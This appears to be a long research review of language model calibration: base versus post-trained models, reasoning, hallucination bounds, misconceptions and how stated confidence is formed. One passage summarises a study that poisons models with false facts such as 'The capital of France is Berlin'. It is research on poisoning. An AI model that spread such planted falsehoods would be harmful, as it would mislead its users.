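There is some direct evidence that models can predict their own answers in this way, though most of it comes from post-trained models. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each question from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a small network to predict the distribution of the answers' meanings from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. They used the predicted spread to predict whether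 the model would be wrong. On trivia, this worked about as well as measuring the spread of 32 actual answers, with an average AUROC of 0.708 against 0.699. On open-ended MMLU questions, it did slightly worse, at 0.623 against 0.647.

A probe trained directly on the models' right and wrong answers did better than either, scoring 0.771 on trivia and 0.679 on MMLU. Predicting what a model will write evidently differs from predicting whether it will be right, even if the first helps with the second.

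### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). None of the questions were multiple choice.

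Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a word or short phrase, answer in a full sentence, or reason before answering (on the mathematics questions only). For the full-sentence prompts, the researchers varied the structure of the example sentences so that the models would word their answers differently. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and compared the sampled confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

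The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all of them were. This held for both single words and full sentences, so it didn't depend on a fixed wording. This result also rules out one explanation for the good results on multiple-choice tests, that base models have just learned the usual patterns in lettered answer keys.

A second prediction concerns post-training. The loss argument works only for a proper loss, such as log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration from a model trained on rewards or on people's preferences between responses, though it doesn't rule calibration out. In the experiments, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fit this pattern. Post-training raised calibration error in all six models, although it also raised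 accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Neither set of results can show which part of post-training is responsible for the miscalibration.

A comparison of three related models comes closer to doing so. Other developers further trained the base model Mistral 7B on examples of instructions with good responses, a stage that still uses log loss. They then trained the resulting model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

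This result matches the theory's prediction, though it comes from a single family of models. It also suggests that some descriptions of the finding are too broad. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "instruction-tuning procedures" systematically break calibration. Training on examples is one of those procedures, but in this comparison it damaged calibration much less than DPO did.

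The third prediction is that reasoning before answering can make even base models poorly calibrated, because a model can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning. On both sets of mathematics questions, base models that reasoned first were poorly calibrated. The same models were calibrated when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself wasn't the cause. On the competition-level questions, Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 2 to 3 points when they answered directly and 20 to 23 points after reasoning.

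These models were underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but often only a modest majority of the samples, or fewer, agreed on it. Suppose that 30 of the 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes. The model's confidence is then 60%, which is too low if the most common answer to such problems is nearly always right, though it does match how often a single attempt succeeds.

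The theory no longer gives any reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't predict the direction of this error. Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on the harder ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether larger models are better calibrated, using accuracy as a proxy for size because developers rarely publish training details. Among base models that answered directly, more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on questions with lettered options, but the loss argument does not require this.

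### A test of the condition itself

Base models that reason first differ in more than one way from those that answer directly, so their poor calibration doesn't establish that the theory's condition accounts for the difference. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore tried to measure how easily a model can predict its own answers. They used a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed.

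They tested five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles, for 15 combinations. For each combination, they sampled 50 answers to every grade-school problem and trained an adapter to produce the same distribution of final answers directly from the question, skipping any reasoning the model had used. This training needed no answer key because the adapter's target was the model's own answers, right or wrong. They then measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's real distribution of answers on new problems.

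The original model was well calibrated in the same combinations where the adapter predicted the answers well. Both calibration and the adapter's predictions were poor in six cases, the five with reasoning and the one where the smallest model answered in full sentences.

The result supports the theory, but less strongly than 15 separate points would suggest. Most of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and answering directly, which the third prediction already covered, and all the questions came from one dataset. The smallest model is the most informative case because it didn't reason first. Its result suggests that size can matter after all, if a model is too small to predict how its own sentence will continue.

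Older work on long texts points to a similar limit. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's uncertainty while it generates text with its actual loss on real text. The two match in the first steps, but earlier researchers found that the uncertainty grows as the generated text gets longer, because errors accumulate. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that reweighting whole texts with a single adjustable number can fix this and also improves the model. Nakkiran and colleagues study the same type of correction. It is simple to state for complete texts, but to apply it, a model that writes token by token would have to anticipate how each continuation will turn out, which may be why training doesn't find it.

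### Calibrated to which text?

Strictly speaking, this theory covers only the distribution of text the model was trained on. Even there, a model could be calibrated overall while being overconfident on trivia and underconfident on recipes, if the two errors cancelled out.

To be calibrated on each kind of question separately, the model must also distinguish the kinds, so that it can learn a different correction for each. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is easy for their four sets of questions, which look quite different from one another. They also assume that text resembling each set makes up a reasonable share of the training data. A correction that helps only on a rare kind of question reduces the overall loss very little, so the model may never learn it. This could be one reason the open base models tested on MMLU had calibration errors of 4 to 10 points, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues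 measured errors of only 0.4 to 1.6 points for the most likely next token in ordinary web text.

The theory also treats an answer as right if it matches the one that follows the question in the data, whether or not that answer is true. Kalai and colleagues note that base models reproduce factual errors from their training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If 70% of the pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer, a model that assigns that answer a probability of 70% matches its training text perfectly, and lowering that probability would increase its loss.

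## Are the probabilities calibrated to the truth or to what people write?

Suppose 100 documents in the training text answer the same question, 70 with the same false answer and 30 with the true one. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, a model minimizes its loss by assigning 70% probability to the false answer and 30% to the true one.

Such a model can still look calibrated to the truth. Let s be the share of writers who give the most common answer to a question, which is also the model's confidence in that answer. Among all questions with the same s, let a(s) be the fraction on which the most common answer is true. The model is calibrated to the truth if

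a(s) = s, for every s.

Suppose a model matches how often writers give each answer, so it assigns 70% to the common answer when 70% of writers agree. Over 1,000 such questions, its calibration error is zero if the common answer is true on 700, even though it assigns 70% to a false answer on each of the other 300. The model is underconfident if the common answer is true on 900 and overconfident if it is true on only 500.

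a(s) need not equal s. If each writer independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority of 100 writers would almost always be right, and a confidence of 70% would be far too low. The two match only if writers share their mistakes to just the right degree at every level of agreement. That would be quite a coincidence, so disagreement among writers probably doesn't fully explain good calibration.

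The documents may differ in ways that a model can detect. Suppose 20 of the 100 documents are reference works and 80 are forum posts, and the true answer appears in 18 of the reference works and 12 of the forum posts. The total is still 30 true answers, but the model predicts best if it gives the true answer a probability of 90% in a reference work and 15% in a forum post. Training a model to predict what people write can therefore reward it for learning which sources are reliable.

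*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that false statements cluster in this way. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2% of events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. The evidence is indirect because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, rather than the writer's mistakes.

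### Repeated falsehoods and scattered errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of the majority example. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and to every incorrect one his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution the same share it has in the training text.

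These are the results for models with 86 million parameters, on problems where all the solutions had the same length.

| Solutions in the training text | Correct share of the text | Correct share of the model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 1 random error | 50% | 57% |
| 1 correct, 2 random errors | 33% | 41% |
| 1 correct, 4 random errors | 20% | 31% |
| 1 correct, 1 error from a consistent false rule | 50% | 49% |

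Correct solutions gained an advantage over random errors, but not over errors that all followed one rule. When the errors followed one rule, the model mostly preferred whichever kind of solution was more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The contrast between random and consistent errors also appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Correct solutions did gain an advantage over that rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

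Popular misconceptions are more like the consistent rule, because people repeat the same errors. These experiments give little reason to expect that training on text will correct them.

But repetition may affect some uses of a fact much more than others. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models, four of them base models, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After training on 1,000 statements per fact, the models gave the false capital a higher score than the true one in 96% to 100% of direct tests.

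The researchers then used the same facts in a game. The model answered seven yes/no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule matched the answers to one of eight cities. The base version of Qwen3.5 9B preferred the false capital in 99.6% of direct tests, but its answers led to that city in only 2.7% of games. When the same model had trained on true statements instead, its answers led to that city in 0.3% of games.

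The game hides part of the effect because its rule can correct one wrong answer. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest base model favoured the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true statements. Even so, most of what the models had learned about capitals seems to have survived. The probability of an answer in one phrasing can therefore depend heavily on how often the text repeated that phrasing, while answers to other questions depend on different information.

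### The writer's certainty and the model's

Most documents state their answers without any sign of doubt, as when a biography gives a date of birth or an atlas names a capital. If a model assigns such an answer a probability of 60%, it can't be copying a writer's hesitation. The remaining 40% must come from disagreement between writers or from the model's own uncertainty about what the writer of a particular document will say.

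A model's uncertainty can differ from the writer's, for example about a birthday. Someone who writes "I was born on" knows the date, and every accurate document about her gives the same one. A model that copied either her certainty or the share of those documents giving that date would assign it a probability of 100%. A model that has not learned her birthday instead gives each date a probability of roughly 1 in 365.

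The blogger nostalgebraist describes this gap in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. When a physics professor's article names the standard method for simulating some exotic plasma, a reader who has never heard of the method can still infer that the professor is sure of it, is probably right, and will write the rest of the article accordingly. A model in training is constantly in this reader's position, because each new token may contain information about the world that the model lacked, and relying on that information helps it predict what follows.

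When the model generates the article, it has to supply the name of the method. It may have spread its probability over dozens of names, but once it has picked one, it continues as though an expert had written it. According to nostalgebraist, this is one reason post-trained models are overconfident, since post-training pushes them to write like experts. The post argues for this without presenting data. The same distinction applies to base models, where the article's confident tone belongs to the imagined professor and the spread of probability over names comes from the model.

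The same reasoning weakens the idea that calibration on trivia comes from disagreement among writers. People who write down the answer to an obscure question have often looked it up, so they should mostly agree. Yet base models are often only moderately confident on such questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were calibrated when they answered directly. If the writers agree, a confidence of 60% has to reflect how well the model has learned the answer they agree on. Counting the answers in the training text would test whether they agree.

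### Why a calibrated model invents facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) introduced the argument that base models must get some birthdays wrong, even after training on error-free text. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over the information in a statement, regardless of its wording. If a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with a probability of about z, each should make up, on average, a fraction z of real text. For simplicity, they assume that the training text is entirely true and that the model writes without a prompt.

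Suppose this text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them appear exactly once. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that no copy of it remained. By the same logic, about 20% of birthday statements in new text should be ones the model wasn't trained on. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to estimate how much a sample has missed.

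A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that were not in its training text. A model that only reproduced its training text would give them no probability, and would be miscalibrated by about 20 points. But the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and each unknown birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right date, so almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

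The simplest version of the theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.7 points. The third term is tiny for statements about who ate what, where and when, because there are so many false alternatives. For birthdays, however, it is 300/364, or 82 points, so the formula guarantees nothing about birthdays on their own.

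The later version by Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem. They imagine an equal mixture of true statements and random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the true statements from the errors. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate at sorting, minus both the ratio of true to false statements and a small calibration term. For birthdays, that ratio is 1/364. Their version also covers prompts, as well as answers such as "I don't know".

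Both results apply to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to make up titles for articles that its training text cites repeatedly. When models make these errors, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

A well-calibrated model can therefore invent a birthday. It gives the invented date a probability of about 0.3%, and dates given that probability are right about 0.3% of the time. Sampling again would probably produce a different date. Birthdays are a clear case of the model's own uncertainty, because no writer's error or doubt is involved.

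### Tests and refinements of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on this relationship. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below that share, which the theorem allows because miscalibration also rose.

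They also trained existing language models further on biographies and repeated a small share of the examples, in some cases only 5%. The repetition made the models overconfident about those facts and reduced hallucination by up to 40%, without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups.

Miscalibration doesn't always reduce hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studied a training method that adds noise to limit what a model retains from any one document, and found that worse calibration went with more hallucination. Under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less, but only if it shifts probability toward facts it has learned.

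Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the basic result doesn't require calibration. Under similar assumptions, any model that produces statements outside its training text will very probably produce false ones, and more training data alone can't prevent this. They also point out that the theory has no independent notion of truth, because a "fact" in it is any statement that the source of the training text might contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. These theorems therefore concern calibration to a body of text, which is calibration to the truth only if the text is true.

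The theory also assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for science, where known results make some new claims more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates such candidates should make, on average, one discovery for every falsehood.

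Researchers trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct proposals, judged against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Copying the frequency of written answers can't explain this, because the training text should not have contained those answers. At least on these tasks, the models must have used patterns in the known results.

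### Common misconceptions

Misconceptions are useful test cases because truth and popular opinion differ on them. The standard test is TruthfulQA, from 2022, which asks about myths such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) calls these myths imitative falsehoods, because models may pick them up from their training text. According to *TriEval* (2026), the main early finding was that larger models were not automatically more truthful. We would expect this if models imitate people, since a better model of human text should also be better at reproducing the mistakes in that text.

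However, a poor score doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated in general. In the example of 1,000 questions, the model is perfectly calibrated if the common answer is true on 700. On a test of only the other 300, it would be 70% confident and wrong every time. Any set of popular misconceptions contains only questions like those 300, where the common answer is false.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that recent models come close to the human baseline on a revised 2025 version of the benchmark, which offers one true and one false answer to each question. But their simple classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions, against 50% for guessing. It used only six features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations. Negation was the most useful clue, because the true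 answer to a question about a myth often denies something. Other researchers trained a language model on the answers alone, and it reached 83%.

High scores could also come from imitation. Many websites debunk popular myths, so the true answer to a well-known trick question may now be the most common one in the training text.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested base models from the OLMo 3 and Apertus families, using checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points during its initial training). Each prompt listed obviously true or false claims with their correct labels, followed by a new claim for the model to judge. The new claim was either one of 287 that sounded wrong but were true, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", or one of 277 common misconceptions.

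The models moved back and forth between favouring what was true and what sounded true, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. The researchers saw similar swings on other tasks, some extreme. On simple arithmetic problems where the earlier answers in the prompt ran 1, 2, 3, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

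This suggests that a base model can contain both kinds of information, and that small changes in training can determine which one it uses. Training on ordinary text may do little to determine this, because claims that sound true usually are true. The examples in the prompts also fit the rules "say whether the claim is true" and "say whether it sounds true" equally well, so a model may have answered wrongly because it inferred the second rule, even if it had the relevant knowledge. Wen and colleagues also measured which answer the models favoured, not whether their probabilities were calibrated.

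### Are models uncertain about the same questions as people?

If models copied human uncertainty, they would be unsure about the same questions as people and divide their probability among the answers in a similar way. Several researchers have compared models with people question by question.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested base and post-trained Llama and Qwen models on 3,202 multiple-choice questions for which there were records of how many students had chosen each option. It looked only at the wrong options. For models with 7 billion parameters or more, the correlation between the probability the model gave to a wrong option's letter and the share of students who chose that option was 0.28 to 0.37. It fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when the text of each option was scored without showing the others.

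When the models answered incorrectly, they chose the students' most common wrong answer about 50% to 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among three wrong options. So models and students tend to make the same mistakes. But a plausible wrong option is tempting to anyone with partial knowledge of the subject, and a model could choose it without having read students' answers.

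Opinion survey questions have no correct answers. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave 2,998 survey questions to five base models and their post-trained versions. They measured disagreement among people by entropy, which is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest if the answers are evenly split. They also calculated entropy from the models' probabilities in several ways. The best measures had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement in every model.

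However, the models did not favour the same answers as people. The base models' top choice matched the most popular human answer on 27% to 36% of the questions, compared with 26.5% expected by chance. Their rankings of the options were no closer to the human rankings than random rankings would be. A model that had learned how many people give each answer would have matched both the disagreement and the ranking.

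Part of the correlation may also arise because the number of options varied between questions, and entropy tends to be higher for both people and models when there are more options.

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to questions with right answers. They tested 15 base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. The clearest results came from 421 general knowledge questions that older adults had answered. When these questions had four options, the models' uncertainty correlated weakly to moderately with disagreement among people. On reading comprehension, the correlation appeared only in some models, and on a large set of opinion questions it was consistent but very weak.

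Post-training made the models' uncertainty less like people's and worsened their calibration on the general knowledge questions. Larger models were more accurate, but their uncertainty was no closer to people's. In Gemma 2 9B, no measure of output uncertainty had a correlation with human disagreement above 0.32, while a linear probe trained to predict that disagreement from the model's activations reached about 0.6. The activations therefore contain more information about which questions divide people than the output probabilities do.

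When the same general knowledge questions were asked without options, the models were well calibrated, but their uncertainty had almost no correlation with people's. This suggests that a model can be calibrated without copying human uncertainty. However, the only measure of human uncertainty available was how long people took to answer, which is a poor substitute for how many people gave each answer. Even with four options, response times matched the models' uncertainty less consistently than disagreement among people did.

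Moore and colleagues also report that the models were generally better calibrated than the people. For people, they averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy on each question, which gave 21 to 23 points with answer options and 44.5 without. For models, they grouped the questions before measuring the gap, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. This favours the models, so the size of their advantage is unclear.

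The correlations are too weak for the models' uncertainty to be a simple copy of the students' and survey respondents' uncertainty. Some correlation is likely even without copying, because obscure facts are hard for everyone. But the students and respondents didn't write the training text, and none of these comparisons counted how often that text gives each answer. The models could still be calibrated to the people who wrote it.

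## When a model states its confidence, does it report an estimate or copy a way of speaking?

The loss argument gives a different result when a model adds "I'm 80% sure" to its answer. A base model minimizes its loss by assigning "80%" the probability that a writer who had given this answer would go on to write "80%", regardless of the probability the model assigned to the answer.

The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes language models in general as having learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". A model may instead estimate whether its answer is right and put that estimate into words. In 2026, one team traced stated confidence to training documents, and another traced it through the layers of a model. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but they studied different models and asked different questions.

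### What confident wording does to an answer

Older work shows how much a base model learns from the way people use confident phrases. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) asked trivia questions, began each answer themselves with a phrase such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and let the model finish. They wrote 50 of these openings and tested them on four sets of questions, mainly with davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model.

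Answers were correct 47% of the time after openings that weakened the claim and 40% of the time after openings that strengthened it. One might expect the opposite, since confident people are usually right more often. On 53 questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other openings. Most of the loss in accuracy came from verbs like "realize", which take the truth of what follows for granted. The post-trained GPT-4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 82% correct after hedges and 79% after phrases like "I am certain".

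Stated percentages didn't match accuracy either. After "I'm 90% sure it's", davinci answered 57% of one set of trivia questions correctly. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated figure was between 70% and 90%, and fell when it was 100%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public collection of training text. In its pages from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, at 436 per million compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those who replied often hedged out of politeness. Of 100 uses of "100%" that the researchers read, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

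These counts are consistent with the results but don't prove the link, because the researchers didn't retrain a model on altered text. The experiment also puts the phrase before the answer instead of after it, as is usual, so the phrase can't be a report on the answer. It does show that a base model's response to confident wording can differ sharply from what the words literally mean, probably because people use them for other purposes. A base model that wrote "I'm 90% sure" unprompted would be drawing on the same text. Percentages in the Pile cluster at 50%, 95% and 100%, so the model might also favour those figures simply because people write them often.

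### From "likely" to a number

To report an estimate in words, a model must associate each word with a rough probability. People as a group agree fairly well on these probabilities. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median human readings of 95% for "almost certain", 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely".

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared 94 people with ten models, including the post-trained ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini. In a typical item, they read that Sonia believes it is unlikely to rain today, then estimated the probability she gives to rain. Seven of the ten models agreed with the human group better than an average individual did. Two of the smaller models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did not reliably give higher numbers for more confident expressions.

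Newer models give similar results. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, mostly commercial and post-trained, to put numbers on 11 expressions of likelihood, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They also disagreed most about "possible", which some people read as close to zero and others as close to 50%. The models gave this word an average of about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and they gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people did.

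Petridis and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern from their pretraining text, since it appears in nearly every model regardless of size or developer. Belem and colleagues found no similar tasks in the public datasets used for post-training, which gives this explanation some support. But neither team compared base models with their post-trained versions, so it is still an inference that the pattern comes from pretraining.

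A model may give sensible numbers for words but be unable to convert a number to a word and back. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, missed by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the 25 points they would have missed by if they had answered "50" every time.

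Agreement with people about vocabulary supports the idea that models copy the scale, but it doesn't show what determines where a model places its own answers on that scale. One result from Belem and colleagues suggests that the model's own estimate of what is true plays a part. They repeated their test with statements that were plainly true or false, such as ones naming the right or wrong capital city. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. But the six models that agreed best with people gave numbers averaging 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. People showed the same bias to a much smaller degree.

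The model's own judgment of the statement seems to affect the number it gives, even when it shouldn't, and to affect it more when the word is vague. A model that only looked up the usual meaning of "probable" would not make this mistake.

### The hedges that models choose for themselves

Interpreting other people's hedges is easier for a model than using hedges consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) asked 13 post-trained models to answer questions from 11 datasets and to hedge when they were uncertain. The study allowed for models using hedges differently from people. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it is nearly sure of, and the word would still be informative if the model always used it that way.

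To find how much confidence each hedge stood for in a model's responses, they used a variant of sampled confidence, which is the share of further responses that did not contradict the sentence containing the hedge. For "I think", for example, they averaged this share over all the model's "I think" sentences in a dataset.

These averages were fairly stable within a dataset, predicting the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. The averages for different hedges were close together, although the models' confidence in individual sentences varied widely.

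Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next. Much of this consistency came from treating "no hedge" as one of the options. Without that option, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models at least, whether they hedge seems a more dependable sign of their confidence than which hedge they choose.

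A model can therefore give a human-like number for "likely" when asked about the word, but fail to use the word for answers it would repeat about 70% of the time. Giving the number requires only knowledge of how people talk, while using the word this way also requires the model to connect that knowledge to its own uncertainty, and this connection is evidently weak.

### Tracing stated confidence to training text

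Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of models' stated confidence in their training documents. They needed models with public training data, so they worked mainly with post-trained models from the OLMo family. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability, between 0 and 1, that its answer was correct.

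For every question, the researchers searched the training text for two sets of ten documents. The first set shared words with the question and the model's answer, so for a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, it might contain pages about the prison. The second set shared words with the request for a probability and the figure the model gave, so it contained text about confidence and probability on any subject. They searched the pretraining text and the post-training data separately.

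They then estimated how much each document had influenced the model. If a model trained on a document, its parameters would shift slightly in some direction, given by the gradient of the loss. The researchers calculated this direction for the document, and again for the model's own exchange, made up of the question, the answer, the request and the stated figure. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

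influence = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|),

where g₁ is the gradient for the document and g₂ the gradient for the exchange. A score near 1 means that training on the document would have made the exchange more probable, and a score near 0 means that it would have made little difference. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the gradient for the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

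Finally, they compared every document about the content with every document about confidence and counted how often each kind scored higher. They then divided the count for content by the count for confidence. A ratio above 1 means that text about the content had more influence, and a ratio below 1 means that generic text about confidence did. These are the ratios for five sets of questions.

| Post-trained model | Pretraining text | Post-training text | Both | Both, without the stated figure |
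|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

OLMo 2 13B leaned towards generic confidence text, while the two smaller models leaned towards text about the subject. Xia and colleagues conclude that models, and OLMo 2 13B in particular, may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, though a single 13-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for an effect of size. Later stages of post-training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but rarely moved it across 1, which may mean that pretraining determines which kind of text dominates.

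The differences are smaller than the ratios make them seem. Leaving ties aside, a ratio of 0.78 means that content won 44% of the comparisons, and 1.42 means that it won 59%. The result for OLMo 2 13B also depends on how influence is compared. Content documents lost most of the comparisons but had a higher average influence score than confidence documents.

The method has other weaknesses, most of which Xia and colleagues acknowledge. A search for shared words misses documents that discuss the subject in different terms and returns some that share only a keyword. Twenty documents are a tiny sample of a training corpus, and one document can belong to both kinds. Influence scores for single documents are noisy and sometimes poorly predict how the model would change if it were retrained without them, so the researchers rely on totals.

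The last column of the table shows the ratios when Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the exchange to check that their results were robust. The ratios hardly changed, but the stated confidence was what they wanted to explain. If the scores are the same without it, they may mainly reflect which documents resemble the question, the answer and the request, and contain little information about why the model wrote 0.9 and not 0.6.

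Even with perfect influence scores, a low ratio would not rule out an estimate, because any model that answers "0.9" must have learned somewhere that people express confidence as a number between 0 and 1, most obviously from text about confidence. A high ratio would not prove an estimate either, because pages about Alcatraz could influence the answer without affecting the model's confidence in it. A more direct test would be to check whether models with low ratios state worse-calibrated figures. Xia and colleagues found no significant correlation between the ratio and accuracy across datasets, but they did not compare the ratio with calibration.

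### Tracing it through the model

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal workings of Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model from Google. The researchers wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or has already done so by the time it finishes its answer.

Their experiments rely on the fact that such a model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given to it earlier, and a line break. Then came a request to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which Gemma was to write its choice. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request, so any confidence found there must have formed before the request.

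The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. To get the pattern, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations at the line break over 25 answers with very high stated confidence, then subtracted the same average for 25 answers with very low stated confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. On new questions, adding the pattern raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it.

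Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62 layers. Steering at the final colon, where the model writes its choice, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token immediately after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, keeping the answer hidden. At layer 25, this recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activations at the next token instead recovered none.

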